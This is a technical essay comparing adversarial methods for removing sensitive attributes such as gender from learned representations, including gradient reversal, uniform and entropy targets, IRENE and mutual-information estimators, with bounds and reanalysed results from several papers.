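Zhao and colleagues turn $H(S|Z)$ into a guarantee about how often an attacker must be wrong. Let $\hat S$ be the attacker's guess at a two-valued attribute, and let $E$ record whether the guess is wrong. Anyone who knows both can work out $S$, so the uncertainty about $S$ that remains after seeing the guess cannot exceed the entropy of $E$. The guess also cannot contain more information than Z, from which the attacker computed it. Together these give

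$$H(S|Z) \le H(S|\hat S) \le H(E)$$

If $H(S|Z)$ is high, $E$ must be uncertain too, so the attacker must make errors. The exact minimum error rate is the value between 0 and 50% whose binary entropy equals $H(S|Z)$. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a simpler but looser formula, in which $H^*$ is $H(S|Z)$ in bits for the optimal encoder:

$$\Pr(\hat S \neq S) \ \ge\ \frac{H^*}{2\log_2(6/H^*)}$$

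| H(S\|Z) in bits | Exact minimum error | Minimum error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.469 | 10% | 6.4% |
| 0.9 | 31.6% | 16.4% |
| 1 (balanced attribute, no information) | 50% | 19.3% |

Even a small amount of remaining information can be useful to an attacker. If Z contains only a tenth of a bit about a balanced attribute, as in the second row, an attacker could still be right up to 68.4% of the time.

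The guarantee holds against any attacker, however powerful, who knows nothing else related to the attribute. Someone who also had the person's first name could do better. Linking the guarantee to adversarial training takes two more assumptions. The adversary must be able to represent any function of Z, and its loss must be averaged over the whole population instead of a training sample. Its lowest loss equals $H(S|Z)$ only under these assumptions.

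Zhao and colleagues could not compute $H^*$ for their neural networks, so they used the loss of the best adversary that training found. Apart from sampling error, this loss can only overestimate $H^*$, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. Suppose that Z indicates gender correctly 90% of the time but the adversary always outputs 50–50. Its loss is 1 bit, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19.3%, while a good attacker would be wrong only 10% of the time. In tests on Adult and a set of face photographs, the calculated guarantees held for all the representation-learning methods, probably partly because the formula is loose. These methods included gradient reversal, which was also among the most effective at hiding attributes.

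### Capacity, data and full training

The defence holds only if the adversary can represent the true probabilities. Suppose that Z has two coordinates, with women at (0,0) and (1,1), men at (0,1) and (1,0), and equal numbers at each point. Z reveals gender completely, but no straight line separates the two groups. The best linear logistic adversary therefore outputs 50–50 everywhere, with a loss of 0.693 nats. This result passes the ceiling test even though Z still contains the full bit of information about gender.

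Xie and colleagues found that the adversary's capacity mattered in practice when they tried to remove the source language from the features of a system that translated French and German into English. Feedforward adversaries did not work, and the experiment succeeded only with a recurrent network, which reads the features word by word. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* also lists limited adversary capacity as a reason information can survive adversarial training.

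The second requirement is enough data, because the theorem concerns the whole population and engineers have only a sample. Hamm bounds the error from sampling for linear encoders and classifiers whose weights are limited in size. If the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the task loss counts ten times as much as the adversary's, as in Hamm's experiments, the combined loss after training is within $44/\sqrt{N}$ nats of the best possible, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For the 1,740 face photographs, that is 1.05 nats, which is more than the 0.693 nats that a representation can reveal about gender at most. Reducing it to 0.07 nats would take about 400,000 photographs. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, but this one gives no useful guarantee for 1,740 photographs.

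Finally, the adversary must reach its optimum after every encoder step. Hamm's algorithm can come close to this with logistic classifiers, but Hamm calls it a heuristic for neural networks, whose training may stop short of the lowest loss. Moyer and colleagues suggest that adversarial methods sometimes fail because the adversary never reaches the minimum, and that training it for longer might help. Xie and colleagues assumed an optimal adversary in their proof but used a gradient reversal layer in their experiments and updated the encoder, adversary and task classifier together, so their theorem does not strictly cover the networks they trained.

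## The case for making the adversary undecided

The guarantee for gradient reversal depends on the adversary relearning fully after every encoder step, which neural networks may not do. Some researchers instead train the encoder to bring the adversary's output close to a probability of 0.5 each for "woman" and "man". If the adversary outputs 0.5 for every photograph, it makes no consistent errors, so nobody can recover the attribute by reversing its outputs.

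*Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) introduced the uniform target for domain adaptation, under the name "domain confusion loss" for the encoder's objective. The adversary in that work predicted which of two image collections a photograph came from. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) applied the uniform target to debiasing in *Turning a Blind Eye*. They noted that gradient reversal penalises correct classifications, whereas they wanted a classifier whose output was uninformative. Roy and Boddeti's MaxEnt-ARL (maximum entropy adversarial representation learning) instead raises the entropy of the adversary's output, which is also greatest at an even split.

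### Two distances from an even split

Both losses measure how far the adversary's output $q$ is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives each of $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. The measure is the KL divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions:

$$L_{uniform} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log q_k = KL(U\,\|\,q) + \log C$$

$$L_{entropy} = \sum_k q_k\log q_k = KL(q\,\|\,U) - \log C$$

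The constant $\log C$ has no effect on training. Both divergences are zero only when $q$ is uniform, but their values differ when the adversary is confident. If $q$ assigns probability 0.99 to one of two classes, $KL(U\|q)$ is 1.61 nats and $KL(q\|U)$ is 0.64. As the adversary approaches certainty, $KL(U\|q)$ grows without limit, while $KL(q\|U)$ never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

Training alternates between the two networks. The adversary minimises its ordinary cross-entropy while the encoder stays fixed, and the encoder then minimises the task loss plus one of the losses above while the adversary stays fixed. Tzeng and colleagues alternate because the adversary's loss and the confusion loss directly oppose each other. Alvi and colleagues' algorithm trains the adversary until its gradient vanishes before each encoder update.

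Neither formula contains the true class, so the encoder's step needs no attribute label. Suppose a company has gender labels for 10,000 of its 100,000 photographs. The adversary can learn from the 10,000, and the encoder can then train on all 100,000 using the adversary's output. Gradient reversal can't use the unlabelled photographs, because calculating cross-entropy requires the true class. Roy and Boddeti point out that not needing the label also helps when the encoder shouldn't have access to it for privacy reasons.

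Because the uniform-target and entropy losses don't use the label, neither generally follows the gradient of $H(S|Z)$, even against a best-response adversary. In the earlier example of an encoder with two codes, moving a photograph between the codes changes neither loss.

### The push on the true logit

Differentiating each loss with respect to the adversary's logits gives the direction in which the encoder's step moves them:

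$$\text{uniform target: push on } a_k = \frac{1}{C} - q_k$$

$$\text{entropy target: push on } a_k = -q_k\big(\log q_k + H(q)\big)$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the adversary's output. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the true class's logit simplifies to $-q(1-q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability of the true class.

| Probability of the true class | Gradient reversal | Uniform target | Entropy target |
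|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | +0.49 | +0.05 |

When the adversary's prediction is evenly split, gradient reversal still pushes at half strength, while the other two losses have zero gradient. If the adversary has become confidently wrong, both of these losses raise the true class's logit again. Neither loss uses the label; both move any confident prediction back towards an even split. They would also even out the output in Roy and Boddeti's three-class example by lowering the most probable class and raising the least probable.

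With two classes, the cross-entropy against a uniform target is the average of two cross-entropies, one computed with the true label and one with the wrong label. The wrong-label half is the loss from Pittaluga and colleagues' experiment. The true-label half pushes the adversary's prediction in the opposite direction, so the average is lowest when the predicted probability of each class is 50%.

The entropy push is weak when the adversary is confident. It peaks at about 0.22, when the adversary gives one class a probability of 0.82, and falls to 0.007 at 0.999. An adversary can easily become that confident about a visible attribute such as gender early in training, before the encoder has removed much. The uniform target's push is then close to its maximum of 0.5. At 0.99, the entropy target's push is still more than four times as strong as gradient reversal's.

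The choice of loss also changes which photographs in a batch have the most influence. In the earlier batch of ten, the one photograph that the adversary got wrong supplied about 92% of gradient reversal's push. Under either of the other losses, all ten contribute equally, so the nine that most clearly reveal gender supply 90% of the push.

### Attributes with unequal classes

Suppose 80% of the photographs show women. If Z carries no information about gender, the best-response adversary outputs 0.8 for "woman" and 0.2 for "man" for every photograph. Both losses are lowest when the adversary outputs 0.5 for each, so they seem to have the wrong target.

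Against a best-response adversary, they still lead to independence. Write $\pi$ for the class frequencies and $p(z)$ for the true class shares among the photographs with representation $z$, which are also the adversary's outputs. Averaged over all photographs, $p(z)$ must equal $\pi$. Entropy is strictly concave, meaning that the average entropy of several different distributions is below the entropy of their average. So

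$$\text{average } H\big(p(z)\big) \le H(\pi)$$

with equality only if $p(z)=\pi$ for every $z$, which is independence. The uniform-target loss is strictly convex in the output, so the same reasoning puts its minimum at independence too. The table compares an uninformative Z with one in which two equally common codes contain different shares of women. The last three columns are in nats.

| Share of women at each code | Average output entropy | Average uniform-target loss | I(Z;S) |
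|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0.500 | 0.916 | 0 |
| 95% and 65% | 0.423 | 1.132 | 0.077 |

In the second row, half the photographs get an output closer to 50–50, but the other half get one further away, and the loss on those outweighs the gain.

Roy and Boddeti state that when the task and the attribute are independent, the optimal encoder makes the optimal adversary's output uniform. Their proof requires the probabilities for each photograph to add up to one, but it leaves out the requirement that the outputs average to the class frequencies, so the result holds only when the classes are equally common. With an 80/20 split, no encoder can make the optimal adversary output 50–50 for every photograph.

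While the adversary is frozen, the encoder does best by moving every photograph's encoding to where the adversary outputs 50–50. The adversary's loss is then 0.693 nats, above the ceiling of 0.500 for this attribute, so its next updates will shift its outputs back towards 0.8, and the encoder will start moving the encodings again.

With balanced classes, the push on the logits disappears once Z is uninformative and the adversary has adapted to it. With an 80/20 split, a push of −0.3 (uniform target) or −0.22 (entropy target) remains on the "woman" logit for every photograph. This push reaches Z only through the adversary's weights, and a best-response adversary gives an uninformative Z no weight. A stale adversary may still give Z some weight, in which case the encoder will keep changing Z even though it is already uninformative.

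These changes can put information about gender back into Z. Suppose that codes A and B each hold half of the photographs, that each is 80% women, and that a stale adversary gives "woman" a probability of 0.8 at A and 0.5 at B. Z then carries no information about gender, but either loss rewards the encoder equally for moving a man's or a woman's photograph from A to B. If the encoder moves only the men, A becomes all women and B two-thirds women. The adversary's output is now closer to 50–50 on average, but Z has gained 0.118 nats of information about gender. Gradient reversal against the same adversary would move the women out of A, which also makes the codes informative about gender.

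Reweighting can avoid the conflict between 80/20 and 50/50. Alvi and colleagues weight their losses by the inverse of each class's frequency. In the example, the weights are 1.25 for women and 5 for men, so each gender has the same total weight in the adversary's loss and the best response to an uninformative Z becomes 50/50. One could instead replace $U$ with the class frequencies, so that the push is zero when the adversary predicts 0.8 and 0.2.

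In *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation*, Preložnik and Špiclin (2026) balance the batches instead. Their network outlines lesions in brain scans, and the attribute they want to remove is the scanner that made the image. With two scanners and eight images in a batch, they take four from each. They write that unequal numbers impede unlearning, because their loss drives the adversary towards uninformative predictions, which are easiest to recognise when the scanners are equally common. They call this loss a confusion loss, the name Tzeng and colleagues gave the uniform target, but it uses $KL(q\|U)$, so it is the entropy target.

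They attached an adversary to each of six encoder layers and ran the confusion step for a layer only after its adversary had stayed above chance by a set margin for a set number of iterations. In their preferred version, which applies the confusion loss to the deepest three layers, the adversaries on those layers finished at 67%, 48% and 50% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Compared with the standard network, this version raised the average overlap with lesions outlined by experts (1 is perfect) from 0.588 to 0.635, from 0.523 to 0.574 and from 0.609 to 0.674 on three datasets that included scanners absent from training. On the training scanners, the overlap barely changed, at 0.772 against 0.773. False detections increased on all four datasets. The ablation study varied the layers and the schedule but not the balance of the batches, so it does not show how much the balancing helped.

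Engineers face a similar question when they try to make a language model forget a text. Maximising entropy, unlike raising cross-entropy, would give training a stopping point, because the entropy over a vocabulary of 50,000 words cannot exceed about 10.8 nats. But giving every word equal probability is the wrong target, just as 50–50 is wrong for an 80/20 attribute. A model that had never seen the text would still expect common words more often than rare ones, so a model trained to maximum entropy would lose its knowledge of word frequencies as well as the text.

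### MaxEnt-ARL's results against raised cross-entropy

Roy and Boddeti compared MaxEnt-ARL with the objective of Xie and colleagues, which raises the adversary's cross-entropy. They used four small problems:

- **Gaussians:** points in a plane, each with a shape to keep and a colour to hide.
- **German:** 1,000 bank customers, with credit rating as the task.
- **Adult:** census records, with income as the task and gender as the attribute.
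- **Yale faces:** 38 people photographed under five lighting directions, with identity as the task and lighting as the attribute.

For MaxEnt-ARL, they froze the encoder after training and taught a new adversary to predict the attribute. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Task accuracy, raised cross-entropy | Task accuracy, MaxEnt-ARL | Later adversary, raised cross-entropy | Later adversary, MaxEnt-ARL |
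|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | not given | not given | 70 | 63 |
| German | 74.4 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 72.7 |
| Adult | 84.4 | 84.6 | 67.7 | 65.5 |
| Yale faces | 89 | 89 | 57 | 40 |

MaxEnt-ARL has the lower leakage figure on every row and loses no task accuracy where both figures exist. But the Adult row is weak evidence about leakage. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) puts random guessing on Adult at 67.8% accuracy. The adversary trained on the cross-entropy encoder scores almost the same, and the one trained on MaxEnt-ARL's encoder scores lower than if it had always answered "man", the more common gender. Scoring below that baseline is a sign of a poor classifier, not of a cleaner representation. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019), which Boddeti co-wrote, scores methods by their distance from random guessing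 in either direction. By that measure, the cross-entropy version does better on Adult, at 0.3 points against 1.9 for MaxEnt-ARL.

Accuracy can miss information about gender when one class is more common. In the earlier table, the codes with 95% and 65% women carried 0.077 nats of information about gender. But the best guess for both codes is "woman", so guessing from Z is right 80% of the time, the same as guessing without it.

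The German result, which looks like the largest gain in task accuracy, is doubtful. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* lists MaxEnt-ARL at 72.5% on the task and 80.0% for the adversary, almost the same as the cross-entropy version, and Klein and Nabi give the same figures after rounding. The papers also differ on the original data. Roy and Boddeti report 87% for credit and 80% for the attribute, while the later paper reverses these figures, so somebody may have swapped two columns. Roy and Boddeti also name the attribute as gender, while the later paper names it as age. If the later figures are right, the adversary was already close to random guessing under both methods, which is about 81% for age.

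The face result is stronger, because the five lighting directions give a guessing rate of only 20% and the gap between 57% and 40% is large. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Roy and Boddeti took the 57% from Xie and colleagues without rerunning the method, and Xie and colleagues had also fed the attribute into their encoder as an extra input and used a learning rate ten times higher. Klein and Nabi list 57% for MaxEnt-ARL as well, apparently by mistake. The 40% is also twice the guessing rate, so much of the lighting information survived. The 2019 follow-up computed its encoder directly instead of training it by gradient steps. A later adversary reached only 20% on that encoder's output, and 86% of the faces could still be identified.

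The closest remaining comparison is the Gaussian experiment, which uses the same small encoder and the same kind of adversary for both objectives. If the two colours are equally common, an adversary with 63% accuracy is closer to chance than one with 70%, but it still recovers some information about colour. Roy and Boddeti also found that MaxEnt-ARL balanced task accuracy and leakage better on two image datasets, and they argue that it converges more reliably.

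### Hiding one class among many

One of those image datasets was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of object in 20 groups of five. The "fish" group, for example, contains aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. The encoder had to keep information about the group and hide the class. An adversary that gives all 100 classes equal probability also gives all 20 groups equal probability, so the entropy target conflicts with keeping the group information.

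Klein and Nabi propose focal entropy to deal with this. For each image, they divide the classes into a few similar ones and the rest, and raise the adversary's entropy within each set separately. For CIFAR-100 they use five similar classes, the number in each group. The adversary can then predict confidently that an image shows a fish, as long as it cannot predict which kind.

In the experiments, a classifier trained afterwards identified the exact class 16% of the time under either form of entropy. It identified the group 82% of the time with focal entropy and 70% with plain entropy. The 16% is about as low as it could be with focal entropy, because a classifier that names the right group 82% of the time and then picks one of its five classes at random is right 16.4% of the time. With celebrity photographs, where the encoder had to hide the person's identity, the later classifier identified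 6.1% of people under plain entropy and fewer than 1% under focal entropy. Task accuracy was 90% in both cases.

Focal entropy does not limit how clearly Z reveals the set of similar classes. This matters little for CIFAR-100, where the task itself reveals the group. In a privacy problem, Z could still narrow a person down to a few lookalikes. Klein and Nabi's method can choose the similar classes using either the attribute label or another model's scores. If it uses the label, the encoder's step depends on the label again.

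### The uniform target in practice

Alvi and colleagues trained face networks for age, ancestry, gender and head pose, training each one to hide the other three attributes. In nine of the twelve cases, the accuracy for a hidden attribute ended within five percentage points of guessing. A classifier could at first identify gender from the age network 99% of the time, and afterwards 56%. The worst case was the pose network, from which a classifier could still identify ancestry 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These accuracies come from curves recorded during training, so they probably belong to the classifiers that the encoder was trained to confuse, and newly trained ones might do better.

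Another experiment tested whether the method stops a network from using age as a shortcut for recognising gender. In one training set all the women were young and all the men older, and in another the ages were reversed. Training the network to hide age raised its accuracy at recognising gender from 70% to 86% with the first set and from 62% to 82% with the second, on test photographs with equal numbers of men and women at each age. Neither experiment included gradient reversal for comparison.

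*Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) did compare them, using networks that detect melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion or lay a ruler beside it, and a network can learn to treat these as signs of cancer. The researchers exaggerated the problem by altering the training set so that the markings, or the rulers, went with malignant lesions. They tested each network on 130 lesions with the markings or rulers present. The scores are AUCs, the probability that the network ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, averaged over six runs.

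| Method | Lesions with markings | Lesions with rulers |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal with an entropy term | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Uniform target | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Uniform target with gradient reversal | 0.949 | 0.958 |

Gradient reversal did better on markings, and the uniform target did better on rulers. The standard deviations were between 0.013 and 0.031, so the small differences may be due to chance. The gradient-reversal method, Learning Not to Learn, also raises the entropy of the adversary's output, so the experiment does not compare plain gradient reversal with the alternatives.

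The hybrid's success is a little surprising, because adding gradient reversal again rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong. With two classes and equal weights, the two pushes on the true logit add up to $(0.5-q)-(1-q)=-0.5$ for any $q$, the adversary's probability for the true class, so the encoder never stops lowering that logit. If the uniform target has three times the weight of gradient reversal, the push stops at $q=0.25$, where the adversary is reliably wrong. This calculation assumes a fixed adversary, but in training the adversary can relearn.

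In a second set of experiments, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used the camera as the attribute and tested five network designs on five test sets, giving 25 comparisons with a network without debiasing. The uniform target improved the AUC in 18 of them, the hybrid in 16 and Learning Not to Learn in 10. The uniform target helped on all five test sets with two of the networks and on none with a third. The paper reports Learning Not to Learn twice for one network, with AUCs that differ by up to 0.028, so some of the 25 differences are probably noise. Removing gradient reversal from Learning Not to Learn lowered the AUC on four of the five test sets, which suggests that its entropy term was not enough by itself. All of these scores measure how well the networks detect melanoma, not how much a classifier could still learn about the markings, rulers or cameras.

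*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami et al., 2019) found almost no difference between the two approaches. The training set had ten kinds of object, with 95% of the images in greyscale for five kinds and 95% in colour for the other five. The network had to recognise the object without relying on colour. Accuracy was 83.8% with the uniform target and 84.1% with a version of gradient reversal that also adjusts the task gradient, a difference well within the margin of error. Without any debiasing, it was 88.5%. A linear classifier trained on the features after adversarial training could still tell colour from greyscale 78.2% of the time, down from 99.0% before.

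## The case for minimising an estimate of mutual information

The uniform and entropy targets both apply to the adversary's output. Other researchers work on the representation itself and try to make I(Z;S) as small as possible. Nobody can compute that quantity directly for a neural network's features, so every method of this kind minimises a substitute.

Suppose Z is a list of 512 numbers. H(S|Z) depends on the share of women among all photographs with the same z, but no two photographs will have exactly the same 512 numbers. Every share computed from the data is therefore 0 or 1. This makes the estimated H(S|Z) zero and the estimated mutual information 0.693 nats, its maximum, even if Z is random noise.

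Older estimators avoid this by grouping or smoothing nearby points. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) say in *CLUB* that these estimators become unreliable when the data have many dimensions, and that their gradients are hard to calculate. Newer methods train a second network and compute the substitute from its output.

### An entropy term added to gradient reversal

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, start from the task loss plus $\lambda\,I(Z;S)$. Lowering I(Z;S) means raising $H(S|Z)$, which depends on the unknown probabilities $p(s|z)$. They get from there to a usable loss in three steps:

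1. Let the adversary compute an auxiliary distribution $q(s|z)$, and raise the entropy of $q$ on the condition that $q$ equals $p$.
2. Relax the condition to a penalty, $\mu$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$.
3. Replace the divergence with the adversary's cross-entropy, which the adversary lowers and the encoder raises through a gradient reversal layer.

The encoder then minimises

$$L_{task} - \lambda\,\text{average } H(q) - \mu\,L_{adv}$$

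The third step reverses the role of the divergence. A large divergence makes the loss worse in step 2, but it improves the encoder's final loss because it is part of the cross-entropy that the encoder maximises. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training the adversary alone would be enough to bring $q$ closer to $p$, but they add the reversal because it makes the attribute harder to predict from the features.

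*Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* cites this method as an example of debiasing by gradient inversion, the approach to which it objects. The entropy term answers the objection only in part. With two classes, the combined push on the true logit is

$$-\mu(1-q) - \lambda\,q(1-q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is now the probability of the true class. Once $q$ falls below 0.5, the second term pushes the logit back up. It can balance the first only if $\lambda$ is at least 3.6 times $\mu$. With a smaller $\lambda$ and a fixed adversary, the encoder never stops lowering the logit. If $\lambda$ is ten times $\mu$, the push stops at $q=0.44$, but photographs for which $q$ is already below 0.028 keep moving towards zero. With a best-response adversary, both terms equal $H(S|Z)$ in value, so the loss has the intended minimum.

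To test the method, Kim and colleagues gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own typical colour in the training images and random colours in the test images, so a network that learns colour instead of shape does badly on the test. They plotted their results, and *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues, 2020) lists the figures. With the least variation in each digit's colour, which makes the shortcut strongest, accuracy was 47.6% without debiasing, 67.6% with the uniform target and 81.8% with Kim and colleagues' method. With the most variation, it was 87.0%, 91.7% and 95.5%. Their method did about as well as a network that saw only greyscale images.

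Another experiment separates the effects of the parts of the loss. One training set contained bright dogs and dark cats, and the other contained dark dogs and bright cats. The table shows percentage accuracy on the set the network had not trained on.

| Method | Trained on bright dogs and dark cats | Trained on dark dogs and bright cats |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 75.0 | 66.5 |
| Gradient reversal | 83.6 | 78.1 |
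| Uniform target | 85.3 | 78.1 |
| Uniform target with gradient reversal | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, without the reversal layer | 88.5 | 86.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, full method | 90.3 | 87.3 |

Gradient reversal alone achieved a little over half of the full method's gain. Adding the reversal layer to the rest of the method improved the result by one or two points. It isn't clear which loss the version without the layer used, because its stated loss still includes the cross-entropy term that the layer implements.

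Kim and colleagues write that their adversary ends up performing badly because the encoder has unlearned the attribute, not because the adversary is poorly trained. Their experiments measure accuracy on the main task, which cannot show which explanation is correct.

### IRENE's training step

*Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a method called IRENE. The paper considers direct minimisation of $I(Z;S)$ either computationally infeasible or possible only with restrictions on the network's architecture. IRENE instead minimises the mutual information between the true attribute and the adversary's answers. For each batch, it computes three updates:

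- The task classifier lowers the task loss.
- The adversary lowers its own cross-entropy. This gradient stops at Z, because passing it on would train the encoder to reveal the attribute.
- The encoder lowers the task loss plus $\gamma$ times the mutual-information score. The score's gradient passes through the adversary on its way to the encoder, but the adversary's weights don't change in response. Otherwise, the adversary would learn to give uninformative answers.

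To compute the score, one could count how often each answer occurs with each true class. But the most likely class changes in jumps, so a count provides no useful gradient. IRENE uses the adversary's softmax probabilities instead. For a batch of $N$ photographs, the joint table's entry for answer $i$ and true class $j$ is

$$P(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n:\,s_n=j} q_i(z_n)$$

and the score is the ordinary mutual information of that table:

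$$\hat I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

In a batch with equal numbers of women and men, an adversary that is always right and certain gives a table with 0.5 in each of the two "correct" cells and 0 in the others, and the score is 1 bit. If it is always wrong and certain, the 0.5s move to the other two cells and the score is still 1 bit. The score is 0.531 bits whether the adversary gives the true gender a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and zero if it always outputs 0.5.

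The encoder therefore gains nothing by making the adversary reliably wrong. Let $a$ be the average probability of "woman" for women, $b$ the average for men, and $m$ the midpoint between them. The derivative of the score with respect to $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{m}{1-m}\right)$$

The encoder lowers $a$ when $a > b$ and raises it when $a < b$, so the two averages move towards each other. If the adversary gives every photograph's true gender the same probability $q$, the gradient on the true logit is exactly the same as with the entropy target. Minimising the estimate also shares the entropy target's weakness, because the gradient is small when the adversary is very confident.

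The score is zero for any adversary output with the same average for both genders, including a probability of 0.982 for "woman" on every photograph. Minimising it therefore need not drive the output towards equal probabilities, although the paper states that it does. Not requiring equal probabilities is an advantage when the classes are unequal. If 80% of the photographs show women and the adversary outputs 0.8 for all of them, IRENE's score is zero, so minimising it does not require the encoder to change Z. The uniform and entropy targets would still push the output towards 0.5 unless engineers reweighted or rebalanced the data.

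### IRENE's results on celebrity photographs

The table shows IRENE's results on CelebA, in percent, averaged over ten runs. The paper trained the networks on balanced data.

| Task | Weight γ | Task accuracy | Adversary's gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | none | 95.3 | 84.3 ± 2.8 |
| Blond hair | 0.1 | 95.4 | 55.5 ± 8.2 |
| Blond hair | 0.5 | 95.3 | 53.6 ± 10.7 |
| Heavy makeup | none | 90.6 | 92.9 ± 0.4 |
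| Heavy makeup | 0.1 | 90.3 | 65.1 ± 11.1 |
| Heavy makeup | 1 | 83.3 | 52.0 ± 9.6 |
| Eyeglasses | none | 99.7 | 69.5 ± 4.3 |
| Eyeglasses | 1 | 99.7 | 54.7 ± 12.6 |

For blond hair and eyeglasses, gender accuracy falls close to 50% without lowering task accuracy. For heavy makeup, reducing it to that level lowers task accuracy by 7.3 points.

The gender accuracies vary by about ten points from run to run, which makes the averages harder to interpret. Runs at 40% and 60% average 50%, but on a balanced test the adversary's answers carry some information about gender in both. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the adversary's errors are symmetrical, the answers in the last blond-hair row carry roughly 0.04 bits on average, which is small but more than an average accuracy of 53.6% suggests. On an unbalanced test, an adversary that ignored Z could also produce this spread. If 60% of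 the test photographs showed women, it would score 60% when it always answered "woman" and 40% when it always answered "man".

A more serious limitation is that these accuracies come from IRENE's own adversary, which the encoder learned to confuse, not from a fresh classifier. The paper also tested IRENE on digits with coloured backgrounds, where the adversary's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It compared IRENE with three other debiasing methods on these digits, but not with gradient reversal. The two-class argument is therefore the paper's only support for its objection to raising cross-entropy.

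### What a score of zero leaves open

IRENE's table contains only group averages, so it can miss a pattern within a group. Suppose the adversary gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 for half the women, 0.1 for the other half, and 0.5 for every man. The average is 0.5 for both genders, so the score is zero. But anyone can identify gender every time by checking whether the output is 0.5.

The encoder is not trained to correct this, because the gradient for each photograph depends on the difference between the group averages, which is zero. The uniform and entropy targets would both push the women's probabilities towards 0.5, because they apply to each output separately.

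The adversary in this example is far from its best response. Its loss is 0.949 nats, well above the ceiling of 0.693. A flexible adversary would soon learn that only women get extreme outputs, but a linear one may be unable to. In the earlier example with women and men at alternate corners of a square, the best linear adversary outputs 0.5 for everyone, so IRENE's score would be zero there too.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

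IRENE's score equals the mutual information between gender and an answer sampled from the adversary's probabilities. The sampled answer depends on the photograph only through Z, so by the data-processing inequality the score is a lower bound on I(Z;S), apart from sampling error in the batch.

Gradient reversal also minimises a lower bound on mutual information, $H(S)$ minus the adversary's cross-entropy, which Cheng and colleagues list as the Barber–Agakov bound. Unlike IRENE's score, which cannot fall below zero, this bound has no minimum.

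A lower bound on mutual information is useful for maximisation, because if the bound reaches 0.5 nats, the true value is at least 0.5. It is less useful for minimisation, because the true value may be anywhere above the bound. The encoder can reduce the bound by removing information or by widening the gap between the bound and the true value. With an upper bound, widening the gap only increases the loss, and reducing the bound to 0.05 nats proves that at most 0.05 nats remain.

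### Estimators that use neural networks

*MINE* (2018) introduced a widely used lower bound. Its network $T(z,s)$ takes a representation and an attribute value and outputs a number. Training maximises

$$\text{average } T \text{ over true pairs} \;-\; \log\big(\text{average } e^{T} \text{ over shuffled pairs}\big)$$

where each shuffled pair combines one photograph's representation with another's attribute. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the result never exceeds I(Z;S) for any $T$, and it equals I(Z;S) for the best one. *ML-PWS* (2025) notes that InfoNCE, another common estimator, is based on the same inequality. In practice, these averages come from samples, and *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) guarantees that MINE stays below the true value only in the limit of large samples.

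Ragonesi and colleagues use MINE for debiasing. They retrain it for 80 steps before each encoder step in the digit experiment and 40 in an experiment with faces. They argue that MINE can train until it converges because, unlike an adversary, it does not compete with the encoder. In their view, an adversary trained that far would leave the encoder with gradients close to zero.

The difference is smaller than they suggest. Take an ordinary adversary's probabilities $q(s|z)$ and set

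$$T(z,s) = \log\frac{q(s|z)}{p(s)}$$

The first average is then $H(S)$ minus the adversary's cross-entropy. The second average, of $e^T$ over shuffled pairs, is 1, so its logarithm is zero. MINE's bound is therefore the same one that gradient reversal minimises. In both methods, the encoder lowers the bound while the other network raises it. When that network is optimal, both bounds equal $I(Z;S)$ and have the same gradient. Any advantage of MINE for an attribute with a fixed set of classes probably comes from the extra retraining and other training details.

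*CCMI* (2019) reports that MINE's estimates are very sensitive to network size, batch size and learning rate. Ragonesi and colleagues found that MINE worked better with large batches and low-dimensional representations, and that training became less stable as they gave the mutual-information term more weight. According to *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025), current theory does not explain whether the training algorithms used in practice find good approximations.

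CLUB, Cheng and colleagues' estimator, is an upper bound if the true conditional probabilities are available:

$$\text{average } \log p(s|z) \text{ over true pairs} \;-\; \text{average } \log p(s|z) \text{ over shuffled pairs}$$

Replacing CLUB's second term with the average of $\log p(s)$ would give I(Z;S) exactly. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of $\log p(s|z)$ over all representations is never above $\log p(s)$. CLUB therefore never subtracts too much, so its value is at or above I(Z;S). It equals I(Z;S) only when Z and S are independent.

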